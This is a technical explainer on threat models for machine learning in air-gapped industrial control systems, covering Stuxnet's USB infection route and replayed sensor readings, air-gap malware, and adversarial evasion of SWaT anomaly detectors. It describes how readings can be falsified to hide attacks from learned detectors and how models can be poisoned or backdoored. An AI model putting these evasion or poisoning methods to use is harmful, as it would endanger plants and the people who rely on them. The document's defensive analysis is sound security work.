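# Threat models for machine learning in air-gapped industrial control systems

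## Air gaps, industrial control systems and what a threat model states

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, controllers, networks and operator stations that runs an industrial process, such as the turbines of a power station or the pumps and chemical dosing of a waterworks. It is a type of operational technology (OT), which means any computers and devices that monitor or control something physical. Plant owners have long used statistical models on these systems, and they increasingly add machine learning models, which learn from past readings to warn of a failing pump, suggest a setting or adjust a valve.

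Some owners also separate the control network from every outside network, which is called an air gap. An air gap prevents many attacks but leaves many others possible, and how much it protects the plant depends on who the attacker is and what they can access. A threat model is the document where the plant's engineers record these facts about the attacker.

### One reading, from the tank to the model

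In an invented water works with a single storage tank, a level sensor measures 2.40 metres and sends the figure to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps and motors. According to the 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the controller then applies a control algorithm to the measurement and a set point, the value the operators want, and sends the result to an actuator. Here the set point is 2.50 metres, so the PLC opens the inlet valve a little further. The level rises and the loop repeats. Each cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes and needs no human or higher-level computer.

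A control server also collects the reading by polling the PLC at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples) and shows it on the operator's screen, called the human-machine interface. The server and screens belong to the supervisory system, or SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). NIST reserves the term SCADA for equipment spread over a wide area, such as a pipeline, and calls the single-site version a distributed control system, but for a threat model the two have much the same parts. Commands follow the same path in reverse, so when an operator types in a new set point, the server passes it to the PLC. An engineering workstation and a historian sit alongside the server. Engineers use the workstation to change the PLC's program, and the historian is a database that stores past readings and commands.

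A learned model normally takes its data from the historian or from the supervisory system's live feed. By then the figure 2.40 has passed through a sensor, a controller, a server, perhaps a database, and the networks between them. The model has no independent information about how much water the tank holds.

The effect of a false reading depends on where it enters this path. If somebody tampers with the sensor, the PLC, the operator and the model all receive the same wrong level, and the PLC moves the valve in response to it. If the value is changed between the PLC and the server, the control loop still uses the true value, and only the people and the model are misinformed. A change in the historian doesn't affect the valve or the live screen, but it corrupts what a model later learns from the archive. A claim that a detector "catches false data" therefore means little unless its makers say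 where on the path the data was falsified.

### Where the models sit

Engineers often sort a plant's equipment with the Purdue model, which runs from level 0, the devices that measure or act on the physical process, to level 5, the company's business network. The examples in the table come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with other US agencies and partners from six other countries. The document groups levels 4 and 5 together.

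| Purdue level | What stands there | Example of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Readings from field devices serve as training data |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | A small pre-trained model inside a controller flags local anomalies |
| 2 | SCADA and operator screens for one process or line | A model looks for early signs of equipment trouble in supervisory data |
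| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian | A model predicts maintenance needs from stored readings |
| 4 and 5 | Office and company networks | Language models and software agents help with business workflows |

CISA places predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models, which produce text, at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. In the simplest air-gapped layout, the gap is between levels 3 and 4. The office's language model then has no connection to the control network, although it may use files that came from there.

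How much harm a wrong output can do depends more on the model's purpose than on its level. CISA distinguishes passive systems, whose recommendations engineers can review through their existing change-approval procedure, from active systems, which influence control directly and can let trouble escalate before operators notice. Passive systems can be further divided into monitoring and advising models. An attacker who defeats a monitoring model can suppress its alarms or trigger so many false ones that operators learn to ignore real ones. An advising model proposes an action, such as taking a pump out of service, which a person must approve. A controlling model acts without that approval, so a wrong output puts a valve in the wrong position unless a separate limit prevents it.

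### The residual test

Most of the monitoring models in the cases that follow are anomaly detectors: models that learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when readings depart from it. The simplest kind works in three steps. It predicts the next reading, subtracts the prediction from the measured value and compares the difference, the residual, with a threshold. If x is the measured value, p the prediction and τ the threshold, then

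r = x − p, with an alarm whenever |r| > τ.

Suppose the tank has a floor area of 10 square metres, with 20 litres a second flowing in and 15 flowing out. Over a minute the surplus is 300 litres, which raises the water by 3 centimetres, so after a reading of 2.40 metres the predicted level is 2.43. A learned model would make a similar prediction from past records, without being given the floor area. If the threshold is 5 centimetres, a reading of 2.44 metres does not trigger the alarm because the residual is only 1 centimetre, but a reading of 2.31 does because the residual is minus 12.

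Choosing τ is the hard part. Engineers usually set it from the residuals of normal running, and might pick the value that 99.9 per cent of them stay under. At one reading a minute, or 1,440 a day, that threshold would still produce about 1.4 false alarms daily from a single sensor and about 72 from fifty. Real attacks may come once in a plant's lifetime or never, so nearly every alarm would be false. Largely for this reason, CISA asks owners to weigh false positives against the base rate of true ones. Raising τ reduces false alarms but lets larger falsifications go undetected, since any smaller than τ triggers no alarm. Some detectors therefore add up residuals over time, which exposes a small error if it persists.

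Other detectors learn from labelled examples of both attacks and normal operation. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020) trained such classifiers on records from a scaled-down power system. The best two, a random forest and a single decision tree, had F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.87. F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with missed attacks and false alarms. The researchers then altered records slightly to mislead the models. Performance dropped by 16 and 20 percentage points, and recovered somewhat after they retrained the models on data that included some of the altered records.

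This early experiment used stored data in which attacks made up 71 per cent of the records. No working plant will have such a high proportion, so the scores are not a reliable guide to daily use. The drop in scores is still useful because it suggests that adding a learned detector to a plant gives attackers another target.

### What counts as an air gap

Under a long-standing glossary definition, two systems are separated by an air gap if they have no physical connection and any logical connection between them is manual rather than automated. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a message to a network-security mailing list, quoted a proposal to add "or wirelessly" to the first condition. The addition is sensible because a machine with no network cable may still have a working radio. Taken strictly, then, an air gap means no cable, no radio link and no automatic transfer, so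 data crosses only when somebody carries it on a disc, drive or other device.

By that standard, a network behind a firewall has no air gap, and neither does one that reaches a distant pumping station over an encrypted telephone-company line. Many plants that people describe as isolated are connected in one of these ways. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), guidance from Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber security agency, distinguishes physical separation from isolation. Physical separation means that the control network shares no active equipment with other networks, not even switches or repeaters. Isolation is the ability to disconnect and keep operating. The Australian Signals Directorate's earlier *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators of critical infrastructure to be able to isolate for three months while keeping critical services running.

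A plant that isolates itself in a crisis differs from one that was never connected, because malware that arrived before the isolation is still there afterwards. A threat model for a plant that was once connected has to allow for that malware and assume the attacker has whatever they could have copied in that time, including the machine learning model.

Data diodes complicate the definition further. NIST's glossary entry *Data Diode* describes a device that lets data travel in only one direction, also called a "unidirectional gateway". NIST's separate entry, *unidirectional gateway*, adds that the hardware is physically unable to send anything back to the source network, while the software replicates databases and emulates the servers that other programs connect to. A typical use is to keep a copy of the historian on the office network, where staff can query it without any of their messages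 reaching the original.

A data diode transfers data automatically over a wire, so a plant that uses one does not meet the strict definition of an air gap. An outward-pointing diode is nearly as good an obstacle as an air gap against an attacker who wants to send commands in, but it does not hinder one who wants to learn about the plant, because data flows out all day. An inward-pointing diode keeps the plant's secrets in but lets through whatever the sender chooses to send.

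### What an isolated plant still lets in

Even a strictly air-gapped plant regularly takes in software and equipment from outside. Someone has to download updates for operating systems, controller software and virus signatures elsewhere and carry them in on installation media. Contractors connect their laptops to the equipment they service. Replacement parts such as controllers and smart sensors come with their own software, and CISA notes that some industrial devices now have built-in AI and may need an internet connection to work. Stuxnet, the best-known malware to cross an air gap, was designed to take advantage of removable media.

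Machine learning adds repeated transfers across the air gap. Training a model takes a long record of readings and often more computing power than a control room has, so the plant exports historian data, someone outside trains the model, and the plant imports the finished file. The exported data shows in detail how the plant behaves, and few people at the plant can read or check the file that comes back. When the process changes, for example with a new pump or a different water source, the model becomes less accurate and has to be retrained, which repeats both transfers. A plant that trains on site avoids them, but it still has to bring in the training software and usually a model to start from.

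Researchers have also moved data across air gaps by sound, heat and stray radio emissions. These demonstrations generally require malware already on the isolated machine, so an attacker would first have to cross the gap in one of the ways described above. They are therefore a lesser worry for most plants.

### What isolation costs each side

Disconnecting a plant from the internet stops a remote attacker from sending the model trial inputs and studying its outputs, a method used in many attacks on online models. It also stops them from sending commands to the PLC or to malware they have already installed. An attack on an isolated plant therefore has to run from instructions prepared in advance, with no chance to correct mistakes, or have help from someone inside.

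An air gap also makes the defender's work harder. Patches arrive late because a person has to fetch, test and carry each one, and known faults stay open in the meantime. A security company that watches a hundred plants for signs of the same intruder cannot watch an isolated one, so the plant's staff have to read their own logs. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that isolation also creates manual work and cuts off services that control networks often share with the office, including backup, user identities, certificates and time. Losing the time service matters for a detector that compares readings from different devices, because their clocks have to agree. A clock that drifts can produce residuals on its own.

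Certificates matter most for incoming files. A supplier signs an update or a model file with a secret key, and the plant checks the signature against the supplier's public key. If a thief steals the secret key, the supplier revokes it and publishes the revocation. A connected computer can look that up within seconds, but an isolated one relies on the last revocation list that somebody carried in. If that list is six months old and the supplier revoked the key more recently, the plant will accept a file that the thief signed last week, because the signature is still mathematically valid.

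### Writing the threat model

A threat model for a plant with a learned component has five parts. For the invented water works they might read as follows:

- Asset: a tank level within safe limits, and operators who know what the level is.
- Goal: the attacker wants the tank to overflow without an alarm.
- Access: the attacker services the level sensor and can change what it reports, and can reach nothing beyond the PLC.
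- Knowledge: the attacker knows which make of detector the plant uses, but not its threshold.
- Trusted base: the PLC, the network, the historian, the model file and the staff who load updates. The attacker cannot alter any of these.

Every line of the threat model limits what a test can prove. If the detector passes against this attacker, the engineers have learnt something about sensor tampering. If the same contractor also brings in the model updates, the model file is no longer part of the trusted base, and the earlier result no longer covers the plant, even though no device has changed.

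The trusted base needs the closest scrutiny, because components that nobody considered easily end up in it. *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018) offers a systematic way to check it, naming four actors in the making and use of a model: the outside cloud platform that trains it, the supplier of the design or the data, the hardware manufacturer and the user. Each is either trustworthy or not, which gives 16 combinations, or 15 threat models once the combination in which all four are trustworthy is excluded. An air gap does not rule out the threat models with an untrusted cloud platform, because a plant that has never had an internet connection may still run a model that such a platform trained. The plant's threat model therefore needs to list the platform as either trusted or untrusted.

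### The basic attacks on a model

The NIST (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning provides a standard vocabulary for describing the attacker. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which correspond to three of the five parts above. It leaves attacks on the computers that run the model to ordinary cybersecurity. A plant cannot separate the two so easily, because altering the historian is both an ordinary break-in and an attack on the next model trained on its data.

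Evasion means altering a trained model's inputs so that it gives the wrong answer. For example, the contractor falsifies level readings so that the residual stays small. Poisoning means altering the training data so that training produces a flawed model, for instance by adding faulty periods to the archive as normal operation. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The model performs well in every test that lacks the trigger. NIST notes that backdoor attacks usually require control over both the training data and the later inputs, though an attacker who controls the training code or the model's parameters can also plant a backdoor.

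Evasion, poisoning and backdoor attacks require different access. For evasion, the attacker must be able to alter the readings while the plant is running. An attacker can carry out poisoning or insert a backdoor months earlier, in another building, and the compromised data or model then crosses the air gap in a legitimate delivery.

An attacker's knowledge varies separately from their access. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, settings and thresholds, while a black-box attacker knows at most its inputs and outputs. Many real cases lie between the two, and NIST calls these grey-box. Anthi and colleagues place their own experiment in this category because they had the training data and its features but did not know the target model.

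NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical because they use only the interfaces a system offers for normal use. It treats white-box attacks mainly as a way to test against the worst case. For an outsider attacking an isolated plant, however, I expect white-box attacks to be more practical than black-box ones.

An attacker outside an air-gapped plant cannot query its model, but the model file has travelled on a disc and the supplier probably keeps a copy. Anyone who steals that copy can study it on their own computer for as long as they like. A plant that gets its models from outside should therefore assume a white-box attacker unless it has a specific reason not to, and should not rely on a threshold staying secret.

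## Stuxnet and other malware that crossed air gaps

Stuxnet is a family of malware that targeted the gas centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. A Belarusian anti-virus company found it in June 2010, when the oldest known version was already at least two and a half years old. The malware did not use machine learning, and neither did the plant, as far as published analyses show. Stuxnet is still relevant to plants that do, because it apparently reached an isolated network and was designed to send false readings to everything above the controller, where a learned detector normally gets its data.

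There is much better evidence for what Stuxnet's code does than for what it did at Natanz. Analysts have had copies of the code for years and agree on most of its functions. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a study of both the malware and its target, control-system specialist Langner (2013) notes that there is no information on how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the centrifuge trouble in inspectors' reports from 2009 could in theory have had another cause. The identity of the builders is also an inference. Langner points to American agencies, largely because stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is their job.

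### The way into Natanz

Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the time and the computer's details to its own file. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, which the security company Symantec revised in February 2011, uses these records from 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. At one of the five, the same USB stick seems to have been plugged into three computers within about five hours.

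None of this shows how the malware got from those organisations into Natanz. Symantec suggests that a contractor or an insider brought it in, perhaps on a removable drive, but calls its whole scenario speculation. Langner is more confident that the attackers infected the laptops and USB sticks of contractors, whose security was much weaker than the plant's, and that the contractors then unknowingly carried the malware past the guards. His account fits the records well, but an employee with a USB stick could have left the same traces.

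The records also begin only in 2009. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier version, which somebody had submitted to a public malware scanner in November 2007. This version spread only inside project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers. Opening an infected project infected the computer, which then infected other projects, including those on any USB stick plugged into it. Staff needed these files for their work, so they had good reason to carry them around. They now have much the same reason to carry model files into plants.

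Later versions of Stuxnet included drivers with valid digital signatures, because the attackers had obtained two hardware companies' signing certificates. According to Symantec's timeline, the attackers signed one driver in January 2010, and the certificate authority revoked the certificate in July. For almost six months, a computer that checked the signature correctly would have accepted the driver, and an isolated computer with an old revocation list would have accepted it for longer.

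### What it changed in the controllers

Engineers at Natanz programmed their Siemens PLCs from Windows computers. Stuxnet replaced the software library these computers used to communicate with the PLCs, which let it add its own code to the PLCs' programs. If an engineer later read a program back to check it, the replacement library returned a copy without the added code. Engineers could therefore no longer trust their usual inspection tool to show what a PLC was running.

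Stuxnet contained two attacks. The older one, complete only in version 0.5, targeted the system that protected Iran's centrifuges from excess pressure. The centrifuges stood in groups of 164, called cascades, with gas flowing from one to the next. They broke often, so Iran had fitted valves that could cut off a failing machine while the rest kept running. The attack code waited until the process was steady, which could take about a month. It then closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade it attacked, but left open the valves where gas entered. Gas kept flowing in but could no longer flow out, so the pressure rose.

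Analysts disagree about how much damage the attackers wanted. McDonald and colleagues point out that the code allowed for five times the normal pressure, at which the gas could turn solid and do serious damage. Langner thinks the attackers meant to stop well short of that and wear the rotors out early, because hundreds of simultaneous failures would have given them away. Both interpretations are based on the same code, which is not enough to establish what the attackers intended.

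The second attack, in the versions from 2009 onwards, changed the speed of the rotors. A centrifuge motor takes its speed from a frequency converter, a power supply whose output frequency the PLC can set. According to Symantec, the code acted only on PLCs connected to at least 33 converters from either of two manufacturers, and first monitored the converters for about 13 days to confirm that they were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It then raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and let normal operation resume. About 27 days later, it took 50 minutes to lower the frequency to 2 hertz and raise it again. Langner gives the corresponding rotor speeds as 63,000 revolutions a minute in normal operation, 84,600 at the highest and 120 at the lowest.

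### The replayed readings

Before the pressure attack began, the code stored 21 snapshots of the PLC's sensor inputs, one second apart. During the attack, it replayed them in a loop in place of the real inputs. The PLC's legitimate program kept running on the old values, but its commands to the valves no longer had any effect. The operators' screens took their data from the PLC, so they also showed the old values.

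The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011) records that Langner published the finding in November 2010 and that Symantec confirmed it the following February. Both had studied only a disabled copy of the attack by then. McDonald and colleagues later found the same 21 snapshots in the working version.

Langner also assumes, though with less confidence, that Stuxnet altered the calibration of the small separate controllers that handled the pressure-relief valves, so that they interpreted any pressure as normal. If he is right, the falsification began before the readings reached the main PLC.

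The two main analyses differ on how Stuxnet hid the speed attack. Symantec wrote in 2011 that Stuxnet recorded earlier frequencies and played them back to the supervisory software. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. In his account, the speed attack suspended the PLC's normal program, which therefore stopped updating the speeds in its memory, and any supervisory software would have continued to read the last values from before the attack. Langner wrote later and explains the mechanism in more detail, so his version is probably the better one. In both versions, the screens show normal speeds while the rotors spin far outside their normal range.

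### What a learned detector would have seen

A residual detector like the one for the water tank would have missed the attack if Natanz had run it on its pressure readings. Stuxnet replayed genuine readings from healthy cascades, so the residuals would have been as small as on any other day. A threshold low enough to flag them would also have set off alarms during normal operation. A larger or better-trained model would have had the same problem, because it would have received the same inputs.

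Repetition can reveal such a replay. Real pressure readings contain small fluctuations that almost never recur in the same order, whereas a 21-second loop would recur about 350 times in the two hours or so that the attack could last. A data historian that stored one value a minute would still have recorded the repetition, because sampling that loop every 60 seconds gives the same seven values over and over. An ordinary residual test doesn't look for repeats, but a few extra lines of code would, and control engineers have developed formal tests for replayed data. A check for exact repeats can raise false alarms if the instrument rounds heavily and the pressure is steady, because genuine readings then repeat too. An attacker who expects the check can also make a longer recording to evade it.

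Even that clue was missing in the speed attack. Frequency converters hold the speed constant, so the supervisory system normally shows an unchanging number.

The false readings would also have stayed in the historian's archive. A maintenance model trained on that archive afterwards could not have learnt the warning signs of rotor failure, because the data would have shown weeks of apparently perfect operation before the rotors broke.

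A sensor on a separate data path could have detected the speed changes. Langner points out that staff should have been able to hear 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. A microphone with its own cable and recorder would have picked up the same change, as would a meter on the motors' power supply. During the first speed attack, the meter would have read 1,410 hertz while the PLC's memory still held about 1,050, a residual of about 360 hertz, which is large enough to detect without machine learning.

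However, the separation has to be real. Natanz already had far more instruments than the European plant on which its design was based, but the infected controllers stood between the pressure sensors and the operators. Another screen showing the same data would not have helped, and if Langner is right about the calibration, neither would a second connection to the same pressure controller.

Timing matters as well. A meter that took one reading an hour would have had only a one-in-four chance of catching the 15-minute burst.

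A detector would have been hard to train at Natanz because centrifuges routinely broke there during normal operation. Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, which its makers wanted to look like poor reliability. A model that monitored rotors for signs of failure would have raised alarms constantly or learnt to treat failures as normal. Comparing two independent measurements of the same speed avoids this problem, since a worn rotor doesn't make two meters give different readings.

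All of this assumes that the attackers could not alter the separate sensor. They knew the plant in great detail and would probably have learnt of the sensor. If the contractor who carried in the malware had also serviced the sensor, it would not have belonged in the trusted base.

### Seventeen frameworks

Stuxnet's use of USB drives was typical of malware that crosses air gaps, though what it did to machinery was unusual. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) reviewed all publicly known malware frameworks (sets of components that work together) for attacking air-gapped networks and counted 17 over 15 years. All of them attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to move data across the gap. More than three-quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on Windows's autorun feature, which can start a program when somebody plugs in a drive.

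ESET counted malware only if it provided a hidden offline channel between the isolated system and the attacker, either in both directions or outwards only. This rule would exclude malware that entered an isolated plant, did its damage and never communicated again, as well as most tampered installers. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often saboteurs cross air gaps, though it is good evidence about spies.

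The count of 17 also includes only frameworks that somebody found. ESET discovers much new malware through reports that its products send from customers' computers, but isolated computers send none. Some frameworks had been active for years before anyone exposed them. All the known frameworks attacked Windows, which may partly reflect where anti-virus companies look.

ESET states that all 17 were designed for some form of espionage. Stuxnet is among them, since the list of names published by SecurityWeek reaches 17 only with Stuxnet included, and *Jumping the air gap*, Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz's slides from ESET's conference talk on the study, uses Stuxnet's autorun file as an example. ESET's post also mentions sabotage "at least in one case". Espionage was not Stuxnet's purpose, but it did report the names, addresses and basic configuration of infected computers to its makers, so the two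 statements are compatible if "some form of espionage" is read broadly.

Later summaries lost this distinction. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group with air gap capable tools targets systems in Europe* (2024) states that the purpose of attacks on air-gapped networks "is always espionage". That description fits GoldenJackal, which very likely aimed to steal confidential information, especially from important machines that might not be connected to the internet. But a plant owner who took it literally would leave out the case in ESET's own list that most resembles the threat to a plant.

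Removable drives and Windows shortcuts evidently still worked four years after ESET's count. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and linked to a group backed by North Korea. The campaign began with malicious Windows shortcut files and used removable media to infect isolated computers and to pass commands and information between them. Its final tools were for surveillance.

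The sensible first defence is to control the use of removable drives. In its press release on the study, ESET (2021) recommended disabling USB ports wherever staff can do without them, cleaning drives before connecting them to an isolated computer, and preventing programs from running directly off removable drives. The last measure would probably not have stopped Stuxnet 0.5 if an engineer had copied the infected project to the hard disk before opening it, so files that staff need to open require their own checks.

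### The way in and the way out

To spy on an isolated network, an attacker has to get malware in and information out. Most of the frameworks ESET studied used a USB stick for both. Malware on an internet-connected office computer copied itself to the stick, an employee carried the stick to the isolated network, and the stolen files reached the office computer the next time someone used the stick there. In a few cases, no internet-connected computer was involved and someone on site seems to have handled the sticks. About half of the frameworks could only send data out, so the attackers could not send them new commands once they were inside.

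Malware can sabotage an air-gapped system without sending any data out. Symantec found that Stuxnet's makers had built everything the sabotage required into the malware, presumably because they expected the important computers to have no internet access. Stuxnet contacted outside servers when it could, mainly to report infections and fetch newer versions, but it didn't depend on them. One updated copy on a USB stick was enough, because infected computers on the isolated network passed the update to one another. The attack didn't need an outside signal to start either, since the code monitored the industrial process and began when the process met its preset conditions.

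Recording normal readings served the same purpose. The attackers did not have to know the pressure in advance, because the code copied it from the plant's own sensors. This is a serious advantage against a learned detector. An attacker with extensive access needs very little knowledge of the detector, and can hide without a copy of the model or its threshold as long as the code can record data that the detector has already accepted.

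The lack of a link to the plant also created problems for the attackers. Langner argues that they must have tested the code on a working cascade with real uranium gas, which few organisations could arrange. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, and that alone would have made the pressure attack useless. The attackers also could not cancel the operation, because the malware had no function for removing its code from infected controllers. Frequent changes to a plant make this kind of attack harder, but they are not a reliable defence.

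The attackers still needed detailed information from inside the plant. Symantec suggests that an insider or an earlier piece of malware may have stolen the design documents. Some of the information was public, because Iranian television showed the control-room screens, from which Langner could work out how the centrifuges were arranged. A year after Stuxnet's discovery, researchers found Duqu. In *W32.Duqu*, Chien, OMurchu and Falliere describe it as nearly identical to Stuxnet but built for espionage, and they regard it as the precursor to a future attack of the same kind.

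Stealing data from a plant may therefore be the first stage of an attack that sabotages it months or years later. This makes it more important to protect the historian data that plants export for training, because an attacker can steal it from the company that trains the model without crossing the air gap.

### Covert channels and unlisted radios

Researchers have demonstrated covert channels that use signals such as sound, light and radio emissions, but nearly all of them need malware on the isolated computer first, so they only replace the attacker's means of getting data out. ESET found no publicly documented attack that used any of them, although there have been unconfirmed claims. Where sabotage is the main concern, these channels warrant a brief mention in the threat model and little of the budget until the plant controls the use of its USB ports.

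A radio already inside the equipment when it arrives would be more serious. In May 2025 Reuters reported that experts who took apart Chinese-made solar inverters, which convert the current from solar panels for use on the grid, had found communication devices in some of them that were not listed in the product documents. Reuters also reported cellular radios in some batteries. Its two sources for the discovery were unnamed and did not name the manufacturers, and Reuters could not determine how many units the experts had examined. The report did not establish that anyone had installed the devices to do harm or had ever used them to do so. An unlisted part may be left over from another model or intended for remote servicing.

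The report also did not concern air-gapped plants, and many solar inverters are connected to the internet anyway. But a plant with a working cellular radio in its equipment would have no air gap, whatever its network diagram showed, and an attacker who controlled the radio would have a way in and out without a USB stick. Few buyers can rule out such a radio from the paperwork. An owner can open a sample of new devices and check for radio signals, or else list the manufacturer in the trusted base.

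## Tampered sensors that hide an attack from a trained detector

An attacker who can only tamper with a sensor has much less power than Stuxnet's makers, who had to get code into the controllers. But sensors are often easier to reach, and an air gap doesn't protect them because the false reading travels to the controller over the plant's own cable. Most tests of trained detectors against such attackers use data from one small water plant in Singapore, and the results depend heavily on whether the controller receives the same false reading as the detector.

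### The malicious-sensor model

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) define an attacker who can replace a sensor with a malicious one, reprogram it, change its calibration, influence it from outside (with a false echo, for example) or send false data over the cable or radio link to the PLC. The attacker knows the sensor's past readings and can report any value, but cannot enter the network between the PLC and the supervisory system. The PLC and the detector therefore receive the same false value.

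Researchers first used this malicious-sensor model for wireless sensor networks. According to *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), a real-world attack-and-defence exercise for smart grids used it too.

Kravchik and Shabtai consider this threat model realistic because many plants have sensors spread over a large area, while the PLC that reads them is in a guarded and monitored building. They think this attacker is much more likely than one who controls the plant's internal network. In *NoiSense*, Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017) point out that water networks and power grids can extend for hundreds of miles, so guarding every device is hard. Their possible attackers include contractors, technicians and, for meters, customers who want to pay less. They also report that in some systems, cutting the wire between a sensor and its controller raises no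 alarm by default.

The argument is weaker where the PLC is also at the remote site. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) gives the example of an attacker who gets into a remote electricity substation and installs malware in the PLC there. That attacker can send false readings to the supervisory system while the PLC works with the true ones. The malicious-sensor model rules out this kind of attack, so a plant's engineers should check that every PLC has better physical protection than its sensors before they adopt the model.

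### The SWaT testbed

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) is a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) gives its output as five gallons (about 19 litres) a minute. Water passes through six stages, including fine filtration, ultraviolet treatment to remove chlorine, and reverse osmosis. The SWaT dataset has 51 values for each second, 25 from sensors and 26 from actuators such as pumps and valves.

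The experimenters ran the plant continuously for 11 days, without attacks for the first seven and with 36 attacks over the last four. The attacks had goals such as overflowing a tank, bursting a pipe or stopping filtration. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, count 946,722 records in total. They describe one attack in which the first tank's level sensor reported a constant 700 millimetres while the outlet pump ran for 20 minutes to empty the tank.

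These attacks were usually not disguised, so a detector's score on the original data shows how well it catches attackers who don't try to hide. To test it against attackers who do, researchers have to alter the sensor readings in the recorded attacks. The experimenters also assumed that the attackers were already inside the system and could override the PLCs' commands.

### Hiding an attack with about three sensors

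In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent neural network on SWaT's normal data. This type of network retains information from earlier readings, and theirs predicted the next value of each signal every second. The detector added up each signal's residuals from the last ten seconds and raised an alarm if any total exceeded a threshold. Its F1 score of 0.856 was among the best published for SWaT at the time.

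One study left out the chemical sensors, some of which had drifted well outside their training range during the test days even though nobody was attacking them. Kravchik and Shabtai also removed unstable signals in 2019. Excluding sensors reduces false alarms, but the detector cannot catch false readings from them. In a real waterworks, the excluded sensors may be the ones that protect customers from a wrong chemical dose.

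The attacker in Zizzo and colleagues' test has more freedom than the malicious-sensor model allows, because the attacker alters only the data sent to the detector. The PLC keeps its own readings, and the physical attack proceeds exactly as recorded. The attacker also has white-box knowledge of the detector and can predict the plant's behavior except for random sensor noise.

The researchers then looked for the fewest signals this attacker would have to control. Their program started with the signal that contributed most to the alarm and calculated false values that would keep all the residuals low, including those of signals the attacker could not alter. If an alarm remained, the program added the next signal and tried again. At the end, it dropped any signal that was no longer needed.

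When the detector monitored only 12 flow and level sensors, it caught 24 of 34 attacks, with two pairs of back-to-back attacks each counted as one. The attacker could hide 23 of those 24 by altering 2.87 sensors on average. When the detector also monitored pumps and valves, for a total of 26 signals, it caught 29 attacks, and the attacker could hide 27 of them by altering 3.74 signals on average. The attacker failed to hide three attacks across the two setups because of sensor noise it could not predict.

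The number of sensors an attacker must alter varies widely around these averages. In the test with 12 sensors, hiding an attack that raised alarms on fewer than six sensors required altering 1.4 sensors on average, while hiding the others required altering 5.63. One attack, meant to run a tank dry, triggered alarms on four sensors, but a single false level reading suppressed them all. The network predicts each signal from the recent history of all the signals, so a false level also changes the predicted flow. The attacker can choose levels that bring this prediction close to the reading from an untouched flow meter. An attacker may therefore be able to suppress an alarm on one sensor with access only to another.

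Replaying old readings, as Stuxnet did, worked much less well. It required 10.26 of the 26 signals on average and left six attacks visible. When the attacker could replace only the flow and level readings, replay hid two attacks, because the old readings did not match the current state of the pumps and valves. Erba and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, also found that attacks become harder to hide as the attacker controls fewer signals. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) reports that their replay attacks performed poorly when the attacker controlled less than 95 per cent of the monitored signals. Stuxnet could replay all its controller's inputs, but a contractor with access to two sensors cannot. A learned detector is therefore more useful against that contractor than it would have been against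 Stuxnet.

Zizzo and colleagues also trained a new detector on the same data and tested the old false readings on it. The new detector missed 18 of the 23 attacks hidden from the original 12-sensor detector and 15 of the 27 hidden from the 26-signal version. Retraining a detector on site after someone steals a copy would therefore give an air-gapped plant some protection, but probably not enough to rely on.

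### When the controller receives the same false reading

Under the malicious-sensor model, the same false reading must make the PLC do something harmful and stay close enough to the detector's prediction to avoid an alarm. Suppose a tank sensor reports far too much water, so the PLC keeps pumping until the tank is empty. If the attacker lowers the reading to reduce the residual (the gap between the reading and the prediction), the PLC may stop the pump before the tank is empty, and the attack would fail.

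In 2019, Kravchik and Shabtai tested this attacker, again with white-box knowledge, on 18 SWaT attacks that used false sensor readings. Against a detector that monitored a single level sensor, their search found false readings that stayed high enough to empty the tank without an alarm. When they added one more signal to the detector, the search could avoid the alarm only with readings that no longer emptied the tank. For some other attacks, the search failed even against a one-signal detector.

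They conclude that operators can trust such a detector's decisions, but their experiment can't support a claim that strong. They acknowledge that they could use only the attacks already in the dataset and could not test the physical effect on a real plant. The search they describe reduces the detector's error but has no separate term that rewards physical damage. A search designed both to reduce the error and to cause damage might succeed where theirs failed.

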